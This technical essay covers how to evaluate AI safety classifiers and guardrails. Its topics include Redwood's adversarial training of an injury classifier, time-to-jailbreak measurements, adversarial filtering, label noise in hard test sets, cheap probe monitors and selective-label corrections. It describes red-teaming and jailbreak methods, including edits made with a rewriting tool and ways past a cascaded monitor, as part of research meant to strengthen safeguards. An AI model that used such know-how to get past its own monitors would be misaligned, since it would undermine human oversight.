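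failure rate = Σ w(x) c(x,y) / Σ w(x),

where both sums run over the accepted test items and c(x,y) is 1 if people labelled completion y injurious and 0 otherwise. (Ziegler and colleagues write the sums over the whole test set, but that would count the injuries the classifier caught as failures.) This is the importance weighting of the first section, with the weights coming from the filter itself.

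Redwood estimated p_accept(x) by generating 100 more completions for a prompt and counting how many the classifier accepted. The weights ranged from 1 to 100. Difficult prompts accounted for much of the system's work, because the classifiers rejected about 25% of random snippets but 50% to 60% of the drafts produced during filtering.

These are the results per 100,000 completions. The simple shares follow from the published error rates.

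| Classifier | Injuries missed | Simple share | Weighted failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| After handwritten attacks | 3 | 4.2 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| After paraphrases | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| After tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 2.7 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The correction was small because the misses happened to fall on prompts with low weights. The weights of all accepted items should total roughly the number of prompts, about 100,000, so the baseline's two misses had a combined weight of about 3. A single miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the baseline's estimated failure rate to about 100 in 100,000.

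Such misses could easily exist without appearing in the test. Suppose that for 50 of the test prompts the classifier accepts only one draft in a hundred, and that the accepted draft is always injurious. With up to 100 drafts per prompt, the system would output an injury for about 32 of the 50. These prompts alone would produce a failure rate about ten times the baseline's estimate. But the test set includes only one draft per prompt, so there is a 61% chance that the classifier rejects all 50 of these drafts.

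The published intervals do not account for this. Redwood computed them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test prompts and recalculating the rate, and no resample can contain a miss that was not in the original test set. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the intervals too narrow.

### Time to failure

Redwood also measured how long contractors took to produce an injurious snippet that a classifier accepted. It assigned each contractor a classifier at random each day, without revealing which one, and divided the total working time by the number of successes. Other contractors checked that the snippets were injurious. In a smaller experiment, Redwood measured the time with and without the rewriting tool.

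| | Baseline | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per failure, with tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes per failure, without tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Those for tool-assisted attacks are far apart, so this test could distinguish two classifiers that the random test could not. The attackers gathered hundreds of failures, while 100,033 random snippets produced two or three per classifier. The middle two classifiers also took longer to break than the baseline, although neither had trained on tool-assisted attacks, so some of the benefit carried over to a new style of attack.

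It is less clear how much a doubling matters. One reader of Redwood's announcement had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Ziegler replied that the classifier was still robust by the standards of most machine learning models, and guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure. The contractors' time of 44 minutes does not refute this guess, because many of the failures they found were not clear.

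Redwood also claimed in its announcement that the attack was about a thousand times cheaper than random sampling, at $8 per failure against $10,000. Another reader objected that contractors without the tool would also easily beat random sampling. The later experiment supports the objection. At the same pay, 20 minutes of unaided work per failure costs about $12, so nearly all the saving comes from having people deliberately look for failures. Redwood thinks the tool helps more with severe failures, but has only anecdotal evidence.

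The time to failure also depends on what counts as a failure. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, 26 times the rate for random ones. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, they could not answer "Unsure" on the test data, so many borderline snippets counted as injuries. One researcher rated the severity of ten snippets per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and rated those that fooled the later classifiers as somewhat milder. The final classifier may therefore have improved more against serious failures than the doubling suggests. But severe failures remained. After about an hour of trying, a researcher using the tool found a snippet in which a character plainly dies.

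The attackers could edit the completion as well as the prompt, and could add sentences that the generator would almost never write. A successful attack therefore proves that the classifier is wrong about a piece of text, but not that a user could get the whole system to produce that text. Redwood allowed these edits partly because they made attacks much faster to collect, and partly because it wanted a classifier that would be reliable in unusual situations nobody had foreseen.

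### Testing each classifier on attacks against the others

The tool-assisted attacks also gave Redwood four new test sets, one for each classifier the contractors attacked. Running all four classifiers on all four sets produces a table of 16 FNRs. The four on the diagonal are 100% because contractors could submit a snippet only if the classifier under attack accepted it.

The other 12 entries also need careful interpretation. Suppose Redwood had trained the baseline again with a different random seed. The copy would make some different mistakes, so it might miss only 60% of the snippets written against the original. It would look much better than the original on that set without being more robust. But the original would also miss about 60% of the snippets written against the copy. A real improvement should make the two miss rates differ.

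Redwood's later classifiers caught most of the attacks written against earlier ones, while the earlier classifiers missed most of the attacks written against later ones, which suggests that training helped. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its weaknesses were probably old ones that training had failed to remove.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a similar design for the reasoning model o1-preview. Testers who did not know how much computation the model was using wrote 20 successful attacks at each of five levels, and the researchers then tested each level on the 80 attacks from the other four. This excludes attacks already known to succeed at the level being tested, but it also means each level is tested on a different set of 80. If more computation makes the model harder to fool, the lowest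 level is tested only on attacks that beat stronger settings, and the highest only on attacks that beat weaker ones, which would exaggerate the difference between them.

### Redwood's reassessment

In September 2022, four months after the announcement, the team published a much less favourable account, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and concluded that it had fallen well short. It regretted the positive tone of the announcement. It did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since poor choices in the training process could explain the results.

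A follow-up check found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation snippets harmless, though people had labelled 67% of them injurious. At the threshold actually used, it caught nearly all such injuries. Training seems to have pushed these snippets' scores just above 0.2% without teaching the classifier to recognise most of them as injuries with any confidence.

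The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the attack method and becoming more likely to flag any text that showed them. A probe can similarly learn which dataset a prompt came from. This would also explain the pattern in the cross-table. One way to check would be to measure the FPR on the validation snippets that people had labelled harmless, about a third of the total, because a classifier that responds to the style of the edits would flag many of those too.

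Redwood had updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted training data, so contractors could reuse simple tricks that worked. Its instructions had also asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which produced borderline cases. The team recommended many small rounds of attack and retraining, and paying contractors to find severe failures. Redwood then moved to simpler tasks that a program could check. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs Redwood Research*, written by outside critics in March 2023, says that, to the critics' knowledge, Redwood had largely dropped the adversarial training project.

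### How testers measure rare failures now

Time to failure has become a common measure for deployed AI systems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares how long experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in two models released six months apart. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time for biological misuse rose 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. AISI still broke every system it tested. The time also varies by type of request within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

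Redwood's contractors clocked in and out, but it can be harder to establish how many hours outside attackers worked. For Anthropic's production classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates those hours from usage logs and a survey, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) relies on the attackers' own reports.

Dividing total time by the number of successes works well if an attacker's chance of success stays constant over time, even when some sessions end without a success. But this average hides the difference between a filter that usually breaks at once or not at all and one that wears down slowly. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) addresses this with a method from medical statistics, used when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It treats the number of attack strategies tried before the first success as a survival time, and plots the share of harmful requests for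 which an attack has succeeded after one strategy, two strategies and so on.

For random failures, Ziegler and colleagues suggested adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into several more likely steps. A tester might start with 1,000 random inputs, keep the 100 that come closest to causing a failure, and generate variations on them until there are again 1,000 at least that close. If it takes six rounds to reach actual failures, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to the internal activations of language models with one to four layers. Searching over real text often found no failing input, which gives an estimate of zero. Their method usually avoids this, but it samples from a fitted model of the activations, so it is only as accurate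 as the fit.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance weighting on larger models. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Direct sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request, rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19%. This much variation between prompts is why a few unseen ones matter so much in Redwood's estimate.

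In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the altered model. They pause generation at intervals, copy the partial texts that seem most likely to turn harmful, and divide each text's weight among its copies. The estimate is unbiased however they choose which texts to copy, but a poor choice makes it noisier. One of their test tasks, generating toxic stories, is close to Redwood's setting.

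These methods use fewer samples, but they all need an automatic way to recognise a failure. For Redwood, a failure is an injury that the classifier misses, so the tester would need a judge that is better than the classifier. Redwood ran into the same problem when it tried to train a language model to write attacks, because a model that could reliably identify the classifier's mistakes could replace it. A tester today could use a larger model that is too slow for deployment as the judge, and have people check the failures it finds. The estimate would still leave out any injury that both models miss.

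## Test sets made of examples another model got wrong

Redwood found very few failures by random testing and paid contractors to find more. A cheaper way to collect failures is hard-case mining, which means running an existing model on data that people have already labelled and keeping the items it gets wrong. The resulting test set is full of difficult items, but which ones it includes depends on the model that selected them. Mislabelled items also end up in the set, because a model that answers them correctly appears to be wrong.

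### Adversarial filtering with AFLite

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) is an algorithm that keeps the items that are hard for a chosen adversary model. It is meant to remove items that a model can get right from superficial patterns, such as the email layout that gave away the label in Fomin's prompt-attack datasets. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite for a set of commonsense questions, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) analysed why it works and tried it on other data.

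1. Train the adversary model on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 items for this and discarded them.
2. Use the adversary model to convert every other item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Train a weak classifier, usually a linear one, on the embeddings of a random subset, and have it predict the labels of the remaining items. Do this many times with different subsets.
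4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that match its label. If 20 classifiers trained without an item and 18 of them got it right, its score is 0.9.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they reach a threshold such as 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with the items that are left. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

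Only the weak classifiers need retraining in each round, which makes AFLite much cheaper than earlier filters that retrained the adversary model itself.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. The researchers argue that superficial patterns had inflated the original score. As some support for this, a model trained on the filtered data, about a third of the original, beat one trained on all of it in seven of ten tests on other kinds of data, although some of the gains were small.

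Filtering can only select items that already exist. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new items to test a live model, see at once whether it fails, and have an incentive to make it fail. Redwood's contractors worked this way, as did the people who wrote items for ANLI, a harder successor to SNLI. Writers can find failures that no existing dataset contains. But their items aren't drawn from a larger pool, so a tester can't compare them with one or reweight them to match it, as they could with a filtered set.

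### The same test data filtered by 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the effects of using AFLite to select test data. They used four datasets and 18 adversary models, all small by current standards. AFLite's weak classifiers learned only from the training data. In each round, 64 of them predicted the label of every test item, and AFLite removed an item if at least 48 were right. They then trained the same 18 models separately on the full training data and scored each one on every filtered test set.

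On MNLI, a dataset with the same task as SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest adversary filtered the test set, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Stronger adversaries generally led to lower scores for all but a few of the weakest models.

The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of this change is probably noise, because the best six models were within 1.2 points of each other on the full MNLI set, and filtering left all the models' scores within a range of about ten points. On Cosmos QA, a set of commonsense questions on which the original scores ranged from 42% to 88%, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering, though their order was not consistent.

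Noise is a less convincing explanation for the drops among models that shared the adversary's base, the pretrained model both started from. Except for the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, these models dropped several places in a ranking of 18, and none rose. They had been fine-tuned separately from the adversary, so a shared base was enough to produce a penalty. This could easily matter for safety classifiers, because many of them start from the same few open models. For example, Qwen3Guard, HaloGuard and one version of PolyGuard all build on Alibaba's Qwen models, so a test set made from the errors of one might be unfairly hard for the others.

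ANLI seems to have the same bias. Its writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. In the tests by Phang and colleagues, most models scored about as well as guessing on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly worse than guessing. Human writers had targeted only two of the 18 models, so this evidence is much more limited than the evidence on filtering.

Filtering also selected items whose labels people disagreed on. Five people had labelled each MNLI test item, and the dataset includes only items on which at least three of them agreed, so the minimum agreement is 60%. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full set, 87.2% after filtering by the weakest adversary, and 73.2% after filtering by the strongest. On SNLI, it fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

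### How a hard set collects label mistakes

Suppose that 10,000 items are labelled harmful or harmless, that 1% of the labels are wrong, and that the selecting model misjudges 2% of both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled items. The model gets 198 of the 9,900 correctly labelled items wrong. It gets 98 of the 100 mislabelled items right, but these count as errors because its answers disagree with the labels. Its mistakes on the other two match the wrong labels, so they count as correct. The builder therefore collects 296 apparent errors, 98 of which are label mistakes. A perfect classifier would score 99% on the full set but only 67% on the selected one.

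Unfortunately, the problem gets worse as the selecting model gets better, because it makes fewer real errors while the label mistakes remain.

| True error rate of selecting model | Items selected | Label mistakes among them | Score of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,080 | 90 (8%) | 92% |
| 2% | 296 | 98 (33%) | 67% |
| 1% | 198 | 99 (50%) | 50% |
| 0.5% | 149 | about 100 (67%) | 33% |

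Label mistakes can also make a worse classifier score higher than a better one. Suppose a classifier handles all 198 real cases in the 2% row correctly but reproduces half of the 98 label mistakes, perhaps because its training labels came from the same annotators. It would score 83%, 16 points above the perfect classifier. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier research in which label errors on common benchmarks could lead people to choose the worse model.

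The example assumes that the model's errors have nothing to do with the label mistakes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on real data, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet that people have relabelled twice. If m is the share of labels in the pool that are wrong, c the share of mislabelled items that the builder selects, and f the share of all items that the builder selects, then

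share of label mistakes in the selected set = m × c / f.

In the example this is 1% × 98% / 2.96%, or 33%. On ImageNet, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to the newer relabelling. The share rose to 28% among images that one classifier got wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of this last group were correctly labelled images of a single object, which is the kind a builder would be looking for. The two relabellings disagree about 14% of all images, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the older one puts the share of wrong labels in the last group higher, at 69%.

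Correcting the labels had less effect on rankings. On ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made of images that another model could not classify, the rankings before and after correction were very similar (Kendall's τ of 0.90). Guo's results therefore give more reason to distrust the scores on such a set than the models' rankings.

Guo also found two hard sets without this excess of label mistakes. To build ImageNet-A, researchers filtered images with a classifier and then had people pick out the clear ones. Guo's annotator judged 10% of its labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole, though the sample was small and many images were too unclear to judge. For AdVQA, people wrote questions about pictures to fool a model. Annotators disputed 10.5% of its answers, compared with 19.2% in an ordinary set of picture questions, possibly because AdVQA's builders had removed questions that annotators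 judged invalid.

### Guardrail test sets built from failures

Label mistakes seem to be at least as serious a problem for safety classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier for user prompts and reviews 1,420 of its apparent failures on English safety benchmarks against the developers' own written policy. It attributes 51.5% of them to wrong labels. Among the apparent misses, 77% were prompts labeled harmful in the benchmarks but allowed by the policy, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Only 3% of the apparent false alarms were label mistakes. A test set of hard harmful prompts built from this classifier's misses would therefore be mostly harmless by the developers' standard, while a set built from its false alarms would need little correction.

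These corrections lowered the false negative rate (FNR) of the smaller HaloGuard model from 9.5% to 3.1%. The corrected figure is probably too favourable. The developers judged the labels by their own policy, so some of the supposed mistakes are differences in the definition of harm. They also reviewed only failures, so a correction could only improve the score. If the classifier and the benchmark both wrongly called a prompt harmless, it counted as a success and nobody checked it. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected figures conservative because the review did not cover every failure, but it does not account for this bias in the other direction.

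RabakBench, a safety test set for languages used in Singapore, includes prompts that particular classifiers got wrong. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) used one language model to write prompts in Singlish, a local creole based on English, and another to check whether a guardrail had misclassified them. They ran this process against five named guardrails, had a person remove prompts that made no sense or did not fit local usage, and kept the remaining prompts that caused a miss or a false alarm. These make up 293 of the 1,341 Singlish items, and the rest are taken or adapted from web forums.

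Chua and colleagues then scored 13 guardrails, including four of the five that had served as targets. Llama Guard 3, one of those four, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 54.8% on the Singlish items, compared with 60.5% for its successor, Llama Guard 4. The newer version may be better, but it also had an advantage because nobody had selected prompts to fool it. Scores on the 293 adversarial items alone would help separate these explanations, but Chua and colleagues report only the combined results.

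The labels are also uncertain. Three language models labelled every item by majority vote. On a sample of 50 examples, each model's agreement with human experts was substantial but far from perfect (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 to 0.72). Any remaining label mistakes are probably more common among the adversarial items, for the same reason as in the example above.

The recent guardrail studies therefore support the 2021 finding about contested labels, but the findings about rankings and related models remain largely untested for safety classifiers. Researchers could test them directly without much difficulty by filtering one set of prompts with several guardrails in turn and comparing the rankings, as Phang and colleagues did.

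### Anthropic's cheap monitors and borrowed attacks

A builder can also reuse attacks that people wrote against other classifiers, much as Redwood tested each of its classifiers on attacks against the rest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) to compare ways of detecting requests for help with biological weapons. A separate classifier can add about 25% to the cost of running a chatbot, so they looked for cheaper methods that reuse activations the chatbot already computes. One was a probe that scores every token (roughly, every word), keeps a running average in which the newest score counts for half, and uses the highest value of that average. This keeps a short harmful passage from being diluted in a long prompt. Another retrained only the last layer of the chatbot's model as a classifier.

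The harmful part of the test set contained about 4,000 synthetic prompts and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers. On the full test set, the retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that uses about a quarter as much computation as the chatbot. The probe did about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much computation as the chatbot, and the probe itself required almost no computation.

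This example shows why selected test sets are useful. Hardly any ordinary users ask for help with biological weapons, so a random sample of traffic would contain few harmful prompts, and even fewer that had already worked against a chatbot. The test set also showed that classifiers with only a few retrained layers did as well as fully trained ones, despite having a much higher loss on held-out synthetic data. A developer relying on that validation loss would probably have rejected the cheaper, partly retrained classifiers.

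The error rates on this test set still do not estimate error rates in deployment. Cunningham and colleagues kept an attack only if an output classifier judged the chatbot's response harmful, so the set excludes attacks whose harmful responses that classifier missed. The harmless part includes OR-Bench, which has many prompts that look harmful but are not, and the researchers expect much higher false positive rates on it than on normal traffic.

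The attackers also knew nothing about the new monitors, so their attacks, which were aimed at other classifiers, may make the monitors look more robust than they are. This is the opposite of the bias in a test set mined from a classifier's own failures, which makes that classifier look worse than it is. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in which people attack the new monitors directly. They note that probes might do relatively worse there, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

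The same caution applies to the results for combinations of two classifiers. Using a low-compute monitor to decide which prompts reached the most compute-intensive classifier sometimes worked slightly better than using that classifier alone, because the two made different mistakes and the monitor removed some false alarms. But if an attacker found a reliable way past the monitor, their prompts would never reach the classifier.

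### Making hard sets more reliable

A builder can try to correct the bias against one model by selecting items with several unrelated models, but the result depends heavily on how the builder combines them. Suppose two selecting models each make independent errors on 2% of the 10,000 items from the earlier example.

| Rule for keeping an item | Items selected | Label mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|
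| Both models contradict the label | about 100 | 96% |
| At least one model contradicts the label | about 492 | 20% |
| The two models contradict each other | about 392 | 1% |

Selecting only items that every model gets wrong produces a set made almost entirely of label mistakes. The effect is weaker in practice because real models share many errors, but it explains the 61% that Guo found with 66 classifiers. Selecting items on which the models disagree avoids the problem here because the rule does not use the label. It would help less in real data, since ambiguous items tend to divide both models and annotators. It also leaves out every item that both models get wrong, and these may be the most important ones for a safety classifier.

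Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, used disagreement between models to decide which labels people should check. Language models from three companies relabelled 32,460 items from nine safety datasets. They agreed completely on 20,133, and human annotators settled the other 12,327. The benchmark keeps both groups, so it is not a hard set, but a builder could make one from the disputed items, which already have human labels. Nobody checked the items on which all three models agreed, so some of those labels may be wrong.

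Another way to separate difficult items from label mistakes is to ask one model the same question several times. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) did this with training data, using four answers per prompt. The model was right all four times on 85% of the prompts, and the study counted a prompt as difficult if the model was right two or three times. If the model is never right, the label may well be wrong. But the model may also have a consistent blind spot, so a test set that leaves out these prompts could omit the failures an attacker would find most useful.

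Relabelling the selected items is more reliable than any of these rules. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, on which a separate group of models scored 22%. Both human relabellings confirmed that 444 of these images showed the labelled object and nothing else with a label. The same models scored 44% on those, so the verified set was easier but still hard. For a safety classifier, the people relabelling should apply the policy the classifier will enforce, without seeing any model's answers. If the relabellers still disagree, Phang and colleagues suggest scoring a model on how well it predicts the spread of human judgements instead of a single label.

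The builder should also record each item's chance of selection and keep a random share of the easy items so that a tester can reweight the results. AFLite on its own does not allow this reweighting. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of other models on a filtered set, and advise against using the adversary model to measure how hard the set is.

Even with perfect labels, a score on a hard set doesn't measure the error rate in deployment. Suppose annotators correct the labels in the example and leave the 198 items that the selecting model truly got wrong. A new classifier gets 138 of them right, or 70%, but it may still be worse than the old model overall. Its overall error rate is about 1.6% if it errs on 1% of the other 9,802 items and 5.5% if it errs on 5% of them, compared with 2% for the old model. Its score on the hard set is 70% in both cases because the set excludes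 every item the old model got right.

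## Measuring a new filter on cases the old filter flagged

Reviewers mostly label what a deployed filter flags, so the stored labels tend to cover its catches and false alarms but few or none of its misses. This is nearly the opposite of a hard set, but it may be the largest and most realistic test set available when the developer wants to replace the filter.

Measuring a new filter on cases the old filter flagged is an example of the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the problem as having to evaluate a new system on data from the decision process that system is meant to improve. Medical researchers call it verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal screening test, so they rarely learn which patients with normal results had the disease. Begg and Greenes published a widely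 used correction for this bias in 1983.

### How the better filter gets the lower score

Suppose a stream of 100,000 items contains 1,000 harmful ones, and the old filter catches 80% of them. A new filter catches 90% of the harmful items that the old filter catches and 65% of the harmful items that it misses.

| | Harmful items | Old filter catches | New filter catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the old filter | 800 | 800 (100%) | 720 (90%) |
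| Not flagged by the old filter | 200 | 0 (0%) | 130 (65%) |
| Whole stream | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 850 (85%) |

The new filter is better, with an overall recall of 85% against the old filter's 80%. But on only the items the old filter flagged, the old filter's recall is 100% and the new one's is 90%. The old filter always scores 100% on this test because the test includes a harmful item only if the old filter caught it. A filter that caught every harmful item in the stream would therefore only tie with the old one.

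The labels show that the new filter misses 80 items that the old one caught. To catch more items overall, it must catch more than 80 of the 200 that the old filter missed, but the stored labels don't cover those. Treating every item the old filter didn't flag as harmless would make the comparison worse, because the new filter's 130 extra catches would count as false positives.

The old filter's precision is easier to measure because it concerns only flagged items. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a medical test's positive predictive value, which is equivalent to precision, is unbiased if the test result alone determines which patients are verified, but not if other information about the patient also affects the choice. For example, if reviewers choose flagged posts that users have also reported, the measured precision will probably be too high.

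### What selection does to the AUC

A developer might try to avoid the problem by using AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the FPR as the threshold varies. Cook (2017), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, analysed how using a classifier to select the test items affects this curve.

In Cook's simulations, every item has a hidden tendency to be positive, and half of all items are positive. The score of the classifier being tested correlates at 0.7 with this tendency. Cook measured the classifier's AUC on 500 random items and on the top 500 of 1,000 items as ranked by different classifiers.

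| Classifier that chose the 500 items | Average AUC of the classifier under test |
|---|---|
| None (random sample) | 0.830 |
| The classifier under test | 0.719 |
| An equally good one, correlation of 0.5 with it | 0.800 |
| An equally good one, uncorrelated with it | 0.936 |

When a classifier's own scores determine which items enter its test set, its ROC curve is lower than it would be on the full set. The items it scored lowest are missing, and many of them were negatives that it would have ranked correctly. The remaining items have a narrower range of scores, which makes them harder to rank. Cook proved that the curve is lower at every point between its ends if the scores and an item's hidden tendency to be positive are jointly normally distributed. The loss was larger for better classifiers.

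The uncorrelated classifier benefits because the two scores rely on independent evidence and, in this simulation, together almost determine the label. A negative item that scores high on the selecting classifier must therefore score very low on the other, which makes it easy to rank. Two safety filters trained on similar data would probably be correlated, so the third row may be a better guide. The size of the bias also depends on the selecting classifier's accuracy. With the same correlation of 0.5 but a much less accurate selecting classifier, the average AUC was 0.832, almost the same as on a random sample.

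Testing only on items the old filter flagged makes its recall look too high and its AUC too low. A developer could conclude from the same labels that either filter is better, depending on the metric.

Cook also tested the effect on real data by training a classifier to predict which white wines experts would rate as good. Its AUC was 0.83 on all the test wines but 0.60 on the half it ranked highest. Cook's correction uses the selected items to estimate how closely the scores follow the hidden tendency, assumes normal distributions, and calculates the ROC curve for a random sample. The corrected AUC was 0.81, even though the scores were clearly not normally distributed.

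The correction is attractive for moderation because it needs no labels from below the cut-off, but it relies instead on an assumption about the shape of the data. Most of the wines were good, whereas harmful items may make up a tiny share of unflagged traffic. If they do, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of a region that no reviewer has looked at.

### Labels from mostly hard or mostly easy items

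Reviewers do not always see the highest-scoring items, because some systems act automatically when the classifier is confident and send only uncertain items to people. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated this and other patterns on 10,000 artificial patients, using one model with a true AUC of 0.84.

The measured AUC stayed at 0.84 when a random half of the patients were labelled. It fell to 0.68 when patients near the model's decision boundary were more likely to have labels, and rose to 0.91 when patients far from it were. Recall was 75% on all patients, 63% when the labelled patients were mostly near the boundary and 85% when they were mostly far from it.

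Selection by the true label left the AUC and recall correct but inflated precision. When positive patients were twice as likely as negative ones to have a label, precision rose from 75% to 86%, as it would if prevalence had risen.

Corbin and colleagues trained models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of three laboratory tests. They simulated a system that advises doctors to skip a test when its result is predictable. Skipped tests produce no labels, so the tests left for evaluation were mostly hard to predict, and the measured AUC was up to 20% too low. They warn that a hospital could scrap a successful model because of this error. A moderation team could underestimate its filter in the same way if it tested the filter only on the uncertain cases it had sent to reviewers.

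### Weighting each label by the chance of getting it

Let π(x) be the chance that item x gets a label. Let D be 1 if it does and 0 if not, and let L(x) be the quantity to average, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Each labelled item contributes L(x)/π(x), and each unlabelled item contributes nothing, so the contribution of any item is

D × L(x) / π(x).

If the labelling were repeated many times, D would average π(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves L(x), so the average contribution over the whole stream is an unbiased estimate of the average loss. This is inverse-probability weighting, a case of the importance weighting in the first section. To estimate recall, the tester sums 1/π(x) over the labelled harmful items that the filter caught and divides by the same sum over all labelled harmful items.

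Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients, 100 of whom have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among biopsied patients, the scan's recall is 50 in 55, or 91%. But doctors biopsy 75% of patients with abnormal scans and only 10% of those with normal scans. Dividing the cancer counts by these rates gives an estimated 67 or so detected cancers and 50 missed ones among all 500 patients. The corrected recall is 67 in 117, or 57%.

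If deployment data also differ from the source of the labels, the tester has to correct for both that difference and the uneven chance of being labeled. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, prove that multiplying the two weights corrects for both under certain conditions. An item that had a 1% chance of being labeled and is twice as common in deployment would get a weight of 200.

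The two conditions that matter most here are that every kind of item must have some chance of getting a label, and that among items with the same recorded features, this chance must not depend on the true label. The available data can partly test the first condition but not the second.

The stored labels in the filter example violate the first condition. π is 1 for every flagged item and 0 for every unflagged item, so every labelled item gets a weight of 1 and the scores stay at 100% and 90%. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls the equivalent situation in medicine extreme verification bias, and explains that the data are not enough to estimate either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

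### A 1% audit and its variance

Now suppose reviewers also label a random 1% of the unflagged items. If the old filter has an FPR of 1%, it leaves 98,210 items unflagged, so the audit requires about 982 labels. Each audited item has a π of 0.01 and a weight of 100. On average, the audit finds two of the 200 harmful items that the old filter missed, which count as 200 after weighting. The new filter catches an average of 1.3 of these two, which adds 130 to its 720 catches among the flagged items. The weighted totals average 800 catches for the old filter and 850 for the new one, out of 1,000 harmful items.

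But no single audit finds 1.3 items, and each harmful item it does find changes the estimated number of misses by 100.

| Harmful items in the audit | Chance | Estimated recall of the old filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 89% |
| 2 | 27% | 80% |
| 3 | 18% | 73% |
| 4 | 9% | 67% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 62% or less |

If the old filter misses M harmful items and the audit includes each with probability π, the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses is √(M(1 − π)/π). With 200 misses and a 1% audit, this is about 141. A 10% audit would reduce it to about 42 but would need ten times as many labels.

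The audit can also rank the filters incorrectly. The new filter appears better only if the audit includes at least one of the 130 harmful items that the new filter catches and the old one misses. The audit has a 27% chance of including none of them, in which case the old filter still appears better.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical studies. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. A published study of a cervical cancer test found no missed cases and so reported a corrected recall of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

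They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had their disease status checked. The corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true 0.750, but 95% of the estimates fell between 0.577 and 0.860. Bootstrapping does not reliably measure this uncertainty, for the same reason as in Redwood's study.

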